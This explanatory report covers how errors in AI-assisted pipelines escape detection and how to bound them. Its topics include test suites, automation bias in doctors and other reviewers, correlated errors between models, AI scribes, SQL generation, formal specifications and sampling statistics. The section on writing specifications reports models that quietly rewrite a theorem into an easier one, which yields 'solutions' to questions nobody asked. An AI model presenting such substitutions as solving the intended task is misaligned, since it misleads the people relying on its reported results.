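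Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* reports that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required some peculiarity of the developers' fix and had to be revised or removed before the main evaluation. Wu and colleagues also describe a filter that runs generated tests on patches and discards those that fail. Of the patches it kept, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's own standard, but it discarded four-fifths of all the correct patches.

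Sometimes the fault is in the program that runs the tests. One audit corrected only the code that reads the test results, which changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. In an older experiment on repairing the PHP programming language, the patched version of PHP was used in judging its own tests. A pipeline should therefore keep the result of each test, not just a final "passed", so that someone can tell a test that succeeded from one that never ran.

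Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged). Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had no chance to respond to comments and the newest one studied was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

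Tests work best when a model rewrites a program that already works, for example in another language. The old program supplies the expected result for any input, so a computer can compare the two versions on millions of inputs. The comparison can still miss mistakes that appear only on untested inputs or that affect something it doesn't check, such as memory use or the order in which the program writes its files.

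New behaviour has no old program to compare with, so someone has to state what the code should do. Ma and colleagues tested whether a model could do this itself. Claude solved 85% of problems without a formal specification and 95% when given a correct one. When Claude had to write the specification, the share didn't improve, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones were correct about the functions they described but left out others that the fix also had to change. A model that misses part of a task when writing the code is likely to miss it in the check too.

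### Human reviewers

People who review a machine's output tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence against it, a tendency called *automation bias*. The simplest way to measure this bias is to plant errors in the output and count how many reviewers catch.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors, so f, the share they missed, was 56%, and they wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They rarely changed their own ratings after noticing an error, so a pipeline that relies on such reviewers should hold back an output as soon as one of them disagrees with it.

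Doctors do no better with routine messages. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary-care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, as epocrates reports.

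A randomised trial from the same year, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how errors in AI suggestions affected diagnosis. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points per faulty case.

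Automation bias may not be this strong everywhere, and expertise helps, but it can't be relied on to prevent the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies that showed clear automation bias had used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found a much weaker effect or none. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a very large effect among 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

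Human review can also work well. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, probably because reviewers can often compare a dictated note with a recording or with their own memory of the visit. In another study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is only one error, but it was not planted for the study. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

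There is less evidence about remedies than about the problem. The trial in Pakistan suggests that training alone is not enough. Tan cites a study in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. A review screen should therefore make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it, and should show the source next to the claim.

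Another option is for the reviewer to reach an answer before seeing the model's, as with the hazard lists. Siddique also describes a stricter arrangement, in which people and the AI analyse a system separately and a lead analyst combines the results, but this loses much of the time the model was meant to save.

### Other models

A second model can review every output at little cost, and it doesn't get tired. The hope is that two checks multiply. If each misses 10% of errors, and they miss them independently, together they miss 1%. In general, if the checks have false-accept rates f₁ and f₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

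f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

When both rates are 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share that gets through, from 1% to 1.9%.

Checks have correlated misses when some errors are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are easy to spot and 100 are hard. Each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, which is 10% overall.

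| Number of checks | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed with 100 hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 68 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 |

The extra checks remove almost all of the easy errors but few of the others. As a result, 55 errors are missed, whereas multiplying the three rates would predict only one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One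 pair from two companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent checks.

This matters for pipelines that accept an answer when two models agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong answers at random, both are right on 64% of questions and they agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Both are then right on 70% of questions and they agree on a wrong answer on 6%, so about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. The 60% is Kim and colleagues' figure, but how often the second model is wrong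 when the first is wrong is an assumption, because their measure covers only questions both models got wrong.

A model that judges another model's answers has the same weakness. In Kim and colleagues' tests, each judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

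Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that in some cases where all or nearly all of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, the test itself was at fault. The models Kim and colleagues studied are also old now, but errors were more correlated among the more accurate ones, which gives little reason to expect newer models to make more independent mistakes.

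A second model is still worth having. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, all eleven systems would have missed the same error in about one case in 6,500, rather than seven in 100. The seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure the researchers had taken. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

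The eleven systems also made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not measure how many were mistaken, though many must have overlapped and the papers had faults of their own. A pipeline that stops whenever any reviewer objects might stop on every paper.

Combining different kinds of checks is more promising than using several of the same kind. In the PatchDiff audit, the comparison with the developers' fixes flagged 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' full set of tests did not flag. Not all 215 were wrong, but the two methods clearly detect different things. In the invoice office, the comparison with the purchase order probably adds more than a third model reading the same scan would.

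### Measuring the false-accept rate

To estimate f, the designer can plant an error in each of a set of outputs known to be right, then pass them through the check under its normal working conditions. The share that the check accepts is the estimate, and planting more errors makes it more precise. Human reviewers shouldn't know which items are planted, and someone has to remove those items before they reach a customer or a patient.

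This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones, and they are often easier. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. Only later versions, with passages deleted as well as altered, separated good reviewers from poor ones. Suppose a check misses 2% of the planted errors but 30% of the real ones, and that 90% of outputs are right. The designer would expect 0.2% of accepted outputs to be wrong, but 3.2% would be.

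A better estimate measures each type of error separately. If the check misses a share fᵢ of the errors of type i, and these make up a share wᵢ of the real errors, then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The *EduPanel* experts missed 71% of the two-point errors, 59% of the three-point errors and 45% of the four-point errors. A designer who planted only four-point errors would put f at 45%. If 80% of the real errors were off by two points, 10% by three and 10% by four, f would be 67%. The shares wᵢ are hard to estimate. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories and doesn't know how common each category is in real papers.

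The best test errors are therefore real ones. The designer can collect mistakes that customers or later audits exposed, although this collection will lack the mistakes nobody noticed. The designer can also run the component on past cases with known answers and keep its wrong outputs. These are the component's own mistakes, so they are as hard to catch as the ones it normally makes. They should be collected again whenever the model changes.

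How often errors occur during the test matters too. In the trial with the Pakistani physicians, half of the suggestions in one group were wrong, while reviewers at work may see one error a week and pay less attention. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with AI reviewers that checked figures in short business briefs against company filings. A reviewer told the true error rate let no wrong figure through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. The study did not test people, but if they behave the same way, f will rise as a model becomes known for accuracy, and a measurement from the first month will be too low by the twelfth.

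### When a partial check is enough

Lijo also offers a simple model of how much checking is worth doing. Suppose an output is wrong with probability q, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and c minutes if it gets through. The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q is greater than

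κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is 0.85%. If the model is wrong less often than that, the time spent checking is worth more than the losses it would prevent. If the model is wrong in 8.5% of cases, ten times the threshold, it is best to check each output for about 11.5 minutes, after which 0.85% of outputs still contain an unnoticed error.

That last figure is the same for any error rate above the threshold. A better model speeds up the reviewer's work, but the results don't contain fewer errors until the model is good enough to need no checking. Making the check quicker does reduce the errors, for example by linking each figure to its source. Lijo also calculates that trusting a model ten times too much wastes 33.5 minutes per output in this example, compared with about 7 minutes for trusting it ten times too little, so it is better to err on the side of checking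 when the error rate is uncertain.

This model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. That is doubtful for omissions, and false for errors that the reviewer has no means of seeing. A designer who has measured f can do without the assumption. If an uncaught error costs L, the average loss per output is (1 − p)fL, and a better check with false-accept rate f′ is worth an extra cost of up to

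(1 − p)(f − f′)L

per output. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, the check misses a fifth of the errors and an uncaught error costs €50. The average loss is €0.50 per output, and a check that missed half as many errors would be worth €0.25, which might pay for a second model but not for a clerk. If an uncaught error costs €50,000, the same improvement is worth €250 per output, and a careful human reading would be cheap.

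An average of this kind makes sense for an office that can absorb many small losses, but it is a poor guide when one uncaught error could bankrupt the company or kill a patient, because no number of correct outputs makes up for that.

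## Steps whose mistakes go unnoticed

A tired reviewer or a weak test at least compares the output with something. In a silent step nobody and nothing makes a comparison, so the false-accept rate is 1. Silent steps have three marks:

1. A wrong output has the same form as a right one.
2. Nothing later in the pipeline breaks if the output is false.
3. Nothing later in the pipeline goes back to the original.

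In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox machines changed digits in the documents they scanned. To save space, their compression software stored one small picture and reused it for characters that looked alike, so a 6 could come out as an 8. The errors were easy to miss because the wrong digit was as sharp as the right ones, the file opened normally, and people scan paper so that they can put it away. The fault was noticed because a scanned building plan showed the same area for rooms of plainly different sizes.

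If a step lacks one of the marks, the pipeline may catch its mistakes. For example, a misread customer number may belong to no customer, in which case the lookup fails.

A plausible wrong value can do more harm than a visible failure. The *RITE* benchmark tested ten models on three versions of e-commerce tasks that differed only in what one tool returned. *RITE* reports that the models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51% to 56% when it visibly failed, and 28% to 40% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The models noticed only 21% to 34% of the wrong values, although they could have recovered the correct one by calling the tool again.

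### Transcription and extraction

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. Unless the clinic keeps a recording, only the people who were in the room can catch a mistake in the note, and they have to rely on memory.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test of such products. The province's purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Of the 20 products the agency later approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as "no masses found", and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score, with no minimum. The approvals took effect in April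 2025, and newer products are probably better. But these errors are all well-formed statements in the right part of a note, and the software didn't require doctors to confirm they had reviewed the note.

Figures from real visits are lower but not small. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found invented content in 11.5% of these and an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% exactly as the software wrote them.

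If serious errors are as common in the unedited drafts as in the others, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, entered the record unedited and with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because doctors have more reason to leave a good draft alone. Some edited notes may also have entered the record with serious errors, because someone who fixes one sentence may miss the error in the next. Some published rates of invented content are as low as 1% to 3%, partly because studies define it differently, as *Beyond human ears* points out.

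Some errors are too obvious for anyone to act on. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors recount that a Dutch-language AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". The errors in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* are more dangerous because they look plausible. A scribe with a camera recorded medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2%. It recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, entered nine wrong dates of birth, and in one combined medicine replaced dutasteride with solifenacin, which is also a real drug.

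A scribe can also pass on somebody else's mistake. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Of the two scribes tested, one carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. The recordings included the patient's Spanish as well as the faulty English, and in a few cases a scribe evidently used the Spanish. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, for example, one of the two notes still mentioned it. The study is small and used the products as they were in August 2025, but it shows that access to the original speech can help a scribe avoid an interpreter's errors, even when the software uses that speech only some of the time.

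### Questions turned into database queries

Many companies let staff ask a database questions in ordinary language. A model translates the question into SQL, the standard database query language, and the database runs it. The database will reject a query that names a column it doesn't have, but it will run any valid query, including one that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

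*ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of the wrong queries in its experiments raised an error when the database ran them. At that rate, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, about 6 of the 200 wrong queries raise an error and the other 194 return an answer. People then receive 994 answers, of which 19.5% are wrong, compared with 20% if none of the queries had raised an error.

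Hong and colleagues found that models asked to review their own queries often break correct ones, which cancels much of the gain from fixing wrong ones.

In a typical case, a manager asks for the total value of orders from customers who complained in March. The model's query matches each order with each complaint from the same customer and adds up the values, so a customer with one €1,000 order and three complaints adds €3,000 to the total. The answer is a single sum of money, as expected, and nothing about it suggests that the query counted an order three times.

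Benchmarks can also hide this kind of mistake. Zhou and Lin (2026) note in *Modular SQL* that the official scorer of BIRD, a widely used test of such systems, ignores repeated rows. When they counted the repeats, one system's scores with three different models fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

Larger databases leave more room for misunderstanding. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses six databases built to imitate those of universities, hospitals, banks and other organisations. Among queries that ran without an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6's returned the wrong rows 13% of the time in databases of 10 tables, 25% with about 50 tables, and 31% with about 170. In the larger databases, a column called STATUS appears in several tables with a different meaning in each. Blank entries can also cause mistakes. In one database, 15% of investment positions have no market value recorded,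 and SQL leaves blanks out of an average, so the average covers only the other 85% and nothing in the result shows this. Newer models will make fewer of these mistakes, but the rest won't necessarily be easier to see.

### Screening and filtering

When a model decides what a person gets to read, the person can notice what it wrongly includes but not what it wrongly leaves out. Suppose a law firm has 5,000 documents, of which 100 matter to a case, and a model passes 300 to a lawyer, including 80 of the 100. The lawyer reads 220 useless documents and can complain about each one, but the 20 that the model missed are among the 4,700 that nobody opens.

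Feedback then makes the problem worse. If the firm responds to the complaints by making the filter stricter, the lawyer might receive 150 documents, 60 of which matter. Everyone is happier because the number of useless documents has fallen from 220 to 90, but the number of important documents lost has doubled to 40.

A scribe also filters, since it selects what to keep from a long conversation. Omissions were the most common error in Taylor and colleagues' study and affected 18% of the notes. The physicians could find them because they had been in the room a few hours earlier. A colleague who reads the same note a year later cannot tell that something is missing.

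Sometimes a scribe records an answer to a question that the interpreter never passed on. In one visit that Rabotin and colleagues staged, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter left out the black stools. The patient answered no, and both scribes recorded that the patient had no black stools. The next doctor would see a clear negative finding and have no reason to ask again.

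### Labelling

Social scientists use language models to label thousands of texts, for example as hostile or neutral, and then test a hypothesis on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that this led to a wrong statistical conclusion in about one in three cases on average, even with the best models then available. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Wrong conclusions occurred even when the labelling was accurate, and they were no less common on tasks where human labellers agree.

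Labels that are accurate overall can still lead to wrong conclusions because a model's errors are seldom spread evenly. Suppose two newspapers are equally hostile to a politician, but one uses more sarcasm, which the model tends to mistake for hostility. That newspaper would then appear more hostile than the other.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile articles | 200 | 200 |
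| Neutral articles that the model labels hostile | 80 | 20 |
| Total that the model labels hostile | 280 | 220 |

The model is right about 1,900 of 2,000 articles, or 95%. But the labels show newspaper A as more hostile, by 28% to 22%, and a standard test gives odds of about 2 in 1,000 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. The researcher publishes a finding that is false. More articles would only make it look more certain, because the model would mistake sarcasm for hostility in those too. (Hand-labelling a random sample can correct the estimate.)

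### Learned substitutes for a simulation

Engineers and scientists often train a model on the results of a slow simulation and then use the model instead of the simulation. The model returns a number for any design, including designs unlike those in its training data.

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the end of a beam sags by L³ millimetres when the beam is L metres long. An engineer simulates beams of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, gets sags of 1, 3.375 and 8 millimetres, and fits a curve through them:

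sag = 4.5L² − 6.5L + 3.

The curve is never wrong by more than 0.05 millimetres for beams between 1 and 2 metres long, so it would pass any test on beams in that range. For a 4-metre beam, it gives 49 millimetres when the true value is 64, so if the limit is 50, the design passes when it should fail.

Here anyone can see that 4 metres is outside the range. But a real substitute may take hundreds of inputs, and a design can combine them in an unusual way even when each input looks ordinary on its own. Replacing the simulation also removes a warning sign. In Tan's wing-spar study, the engineers could tell that a stress value was unreliable because it kept rising as the software divided the shape more finely. They couldn't run this check on a model that returns only a single number.

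### Writing the specification

A sound checker compares an output with a specification, so writing the specification is also a step in the pipeline, and models increasingly do it. A wrong specification is likely to go unnoticed because it is as well formed as a right one, the proof or test still passes, and few people then check the specification against the sentence it was meant to express.

Mathematics offers a detailed record of such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in the language of the proof assistant Lean. People who know both Lean and the mathematics review each statement, but contributors have still had to fix 291 that didn't mean what their authors intended. Of these, 48% left out a condition or otherwise misstated the original. In another 35%, the author had overlooked how Lean treats some object, for example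 that it counts 0 as a natural number.

One definition in the collection was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including those above the polynomial's highest power. Those coefficients are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials was therefore vacuously true, and a prover could have established it in a line or two.

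An audit of 100 statements that the collection uses to compare AI systems found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the original and were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three made a weaker claim. When nobody can prove a statement, people eventually look into why, but a proof of a weaker statement looks like success. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both problems in an older benchmark. A missing pair of parentheses had made one theorem unprovable, and three added assumptions had made a competition problem easier than the one the human contestants faced.

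AI systems have already proved statements that were not quite what anyone had asked for. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems, which a website now collects. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle produced a proof in Lean for number 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the site's wording was vague, and at first nobody could tell whether Aristotle had solved the version Erdős meant. The problem now counts as fully solved, but people had to settle that through discussion because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem.

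In a larger trial, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 of Erdős's problems that the site listed as open. Their paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reports 212 candidate solutions. Experts graded 200 of them and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. About four in five of the technically correct solutions therefore answered a different question.

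*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the 13 in 200 and concludes that a complete Lean proof closes the gap. That seems only partly right. Lean would have rejected the 137 faulty solutions. The other 50 were valid arguments, and Lean would accept them if the formal statement contained the same misreading, which is quite likely if the same model writes both the argument and the statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, complains that models rewrite a theorem as something easier without showing that it is the same question. That is one engineer's experience, though it fits the other evidence.

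Mathematicians have some defences against faulty formal statements. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI provers on the whole collection, and when a prover quickly settles a famous open problem, the usual explanation is that the formal statement is wrong. It also helps if the statement was written before the proof. The Jacobian conjecture was already in the collection when the counterexample appeared, so the formal proof had to use a statement that nobody had written to suit it.

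Proved software has the same weakness. The agents that wrote a compression library in Lean proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that copies every file unchanged would also meet that specification without compressing anything. Tests are a simpler kind of specification, and they miss errors when the author of the code and the author of the tests share a mistaken belief. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a function that looked for a settings file in three places, when on the live system the file was in a fourth. The tests passed because they put their test files where the function looked, and a filter that depended on the settings file stayed off for five days.

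### How long mistakes stay hidden

The function belonged to a personal assistant that Wu has run since March 2026. Its scheduled jobs, about 40 in all, collect information, have language models summarise it and send the results as messages. In eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output found about 70% of them. The system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 other checks at the time.

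In one incident, a malformed character made a request to a model fail. A logging fault then put the error message where the next model's input should have contained research findings. That model wrote up the message as it would any findings, producing an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The user received the analysis in a routine digest.

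In the 60-day incident, a backup was failing because the operating system blocked access to the external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the pipeline recorded this as "normal". In addition, the program that ran the checks looked in the wrong place for the code of 67 of them for months, and recorded a pass each time without running them. Wu discovered this only by breaking something on purpose and seeing no alarm.

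The study covers only one system, and Wu, who ran it, also classified its failures, with Claude as an assistant. Only four of the 22 incidents involved invented content, and many of the others were ordinary software faults of kinds that long predate language models. The tests appear to perform poorly partly because any fault they caught never became an incident. The study also leaves out failures that are still hidden, so 60 days is not an upper limit on how long a failure can go unnoticed.

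Wu also found that the checks in place before each of the 15 incidents reviewed could not have prevented it, although the checks added afterwards would largely stop 13 of them from happening again. Because such checks accumulate from past failures, they give little protection against a silent mistake that nobody has yet thought of.

### How damage grows with delay

Suppose a model extracts 2,000 records a day and gets 1% of them, or 20, wrong. If nobody notices for 60 days, the database will contain 1,200 wrong records among 120,000.

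The uses of those records grow faster than the records do. Let r be the number of records per day, e the error rate, T the delay in days, and u the number of times per day that someone or something uses a given record. By the time of discovery there are

r × e × T

wrong records, and the pipeline has used them about

r × e × u × T² / 2

times, because a record from the first day has been in use for the whole period and one from the last day hardly at all. If each record is used once every ten days, 60 days of silence lead to about 3,600 uses of wrong data. Half the delay would mean half as many wrong records but only a quarter as many uses. After 13 hours, the shortest silence in Wu's study, there would be 11 wrong records and probably nobody would have used one.

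Errors become more common when records are combined into summaries. If 1% of these records are wrong, a report that draws on 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong record, although many of those errors will be too small to matter.

The wrong records look like the others, which makes them slow to discover and laborious to repair. Somebody has to recheck all 120,000 records to find the 1,200 wrong ones. At a minute each, that takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If the fault affected only one model version or one source, a log of which version and source produced each record can narrow the search. Repair also requires the originals. If an office deletes its scans after 30 days and discovers the fault on day 60, it can't repair the records from the first 30 days.

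### What plausibility checks catch

Mistakes go unnoticed less often than all this may suggest, because later steps often catch gross errors without anyone having planned it. A pharmacist will question a dose of 50 grams, and most forms will reject a date of birth in the future. Deliberate plausibility checks are also cheap enough that there is hardly a reason to omit them. Zhou and Lin built one for database queries that flags a result if the query fails, returns nothing, or returns rows of which at least 80% are repeats. On 1,532 test questions, it led to repairs that made about 29 more answers correct, and the model calls cost less than one US cent in total.

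By the strict score, the check missed at least 85% of the errors. About 523 of the 1,532 answers were wrong before the check, and it flagged only 77, some of which may have been right. Zhou and Lin say that wrong results that look normal are outside the check's scope. One example is the total from the manager's query, which counted an order three times. The query returns one row with one total, so there are no repeated rows to find.

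Wrong categories are harder to notice than wrong numbers. In *RITE*, models detected 34% of the numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only about 10% to 12% of the wrong categories. For example, a tool might report that a user who watches local football is interested in "blockchain". That is a plausible interest, so only someone who knows the user would recognise the mistake.

Another common defence is to watch for sudden changes, such as a drug that appears in twice as many notes this week as last. This works for a fault that starts on a particular day, but if the model has confused two drugs since installation, the counts have been wrong from the start and show no sudden change. Like simple tests, plausibility checks catch a smaller share of the errors as models improve. The remaining errors lie within the normal range, and someone has to compare a sample of outputs with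 the originals to find out how many there are.

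## Bounding unnoticed mistakes by checking a sample

Comparing a random sample of a step's outputs with the originals can put an upper bound on how often the step goes wrong, or on how far its errors have moved a total. It can't show that any particular output outside the sample is right.

### How many items to check

Suppose a clerk picks k records at random, compares each with its scan and finds no errors. If the true error rate were α, the chance of such a clean sample would be

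(1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 1% and k = 299, this is just under 5%. A clean sample of 299 therefore limits the error rate to 1% with 95% confidence, which means that a step with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than one time in 20. The sample size for other limits is about

k = 3/α,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For a limit of 0.1%, Tan gives the exact figure as 2,995.

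Checking 2,995 records at a minute each takes 50 hours. Establishing a limit of one error in a million would require checking 3 million records, which would take 50,000 hours, so sampling is practical for ordinary office work but not for steps that must almost never fail. Even a limit of 1% allows about 100 wrong records in a batch of 10,000, and nobody knows which ones they are.

If the sample contains an error, it has to be larger to support the same limit. For 1%, the clerk needs 473 records with one error among them, or 628 with two. The clerk has to choose the size in advance. Someone who checks 299 records and extends the sample to 473 if one is wrong will pass a step with a 1% error rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that figure. Even a step with a 0.5% error rate produces an error-free sample of 299 only 22% of the time, so a designer who expects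 a rate near the limit should plan a larger sample and allow a few errors.

A limit on the error rate limits the money lost only if something also limits the size of each error. If 1% of 10,000 invoices are wrong and ordinary code stops any overpayment above €5,000, the office can lose at most €500,000. Without that cap, a single misread invoice could cost more than all the others together, and finding no errors in a sample would be weak evidence that no such invoice exists.

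A sample can also put an upper limit on the probability of a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates such limits from sampled sessions with an AI system. One version compares a description of each failure with earlier descriptions and counts the failure as new only if its description resembles none of them. In trials that drew on recorded sessions, the limits held as often as they should.

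### Accepting only the confident outputs

Many models give each output a confidence score. A pipeline can accept outputs that score above some threshold and send the rest to an expert. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the pipeline accepts, and *selective error* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Both numbers are needed to judge a threshold, because one that accepts nothing produces no errors. Tan traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

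Suppose an office wants a selective error of at most 1%. Experts label 1,000 of its outputs and find 60 wrong.

| Accept if the score is at least | Accepted (coverage) | Wrong among them | Observed selective error | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 (40%) | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 600 (60%) | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 750 (75%) | 9 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 0 (accept everything) | 1,000 (100%) | 60 | 6% | 7.4% |

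The threshold of 0.95 fails because three errors in 600 could easily come from a true rate above 1%. Only 0.99 passes, so the experts have to handle 60% of the work. The method doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones poorly, the wrong outputs spread over the whole range of scores and the office ends up with low coverage.

The labelled sample must contain enough *accepted* outputs, so it has to be larger than the size the basic rule gives. To get 299 accepted outputs at a coverage of 40%, the experts have to label about 750 outputs.

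### Correcting a total

Often only the total or average of a model's outputs needs to be right, not each output. We can then use a checked sample of the outputs to correct the model's figure as well as to estimate how far off it might be.

Suppose a health service wants to know what share of its clinics' notes record a fall. A model reads 10,000 random notes and flags 30% of them as recording one. Clinicians then read another 500 random notes that the model has also read. The model wrongly flagged 26 of these and missed 6 that do record a fall, so it overcounted by 20 notes, or 4% of the 500. The corrected estimate is 30 − 4 = 26%.

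Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. Let f be the model's mark on a note (1 for a fall, 0 for none) and Y the true answer. With N notes that only the model has read and n that clinicians have read too, the estimate is

(average of f over the N notes) − (average of f − Y over the n notes).

Its margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(σ²/n + s²/N),

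where σ is the standard deviation of the model's error, f − Y, and s is that of its marks. Here σ is 0.25 and s² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the margin is 2.4 points. The clinicians' 500 notes alone would give a margin of 3.8 points. They are less precise because the number of falls among 500 notes depends a good deal on luck, whereas the number of *model errors* among them varies less. (If the question were only about one fixed set of 10,000 notes, and the 500 came from that set, the second term would drop out and the margin would be about 2.1.)

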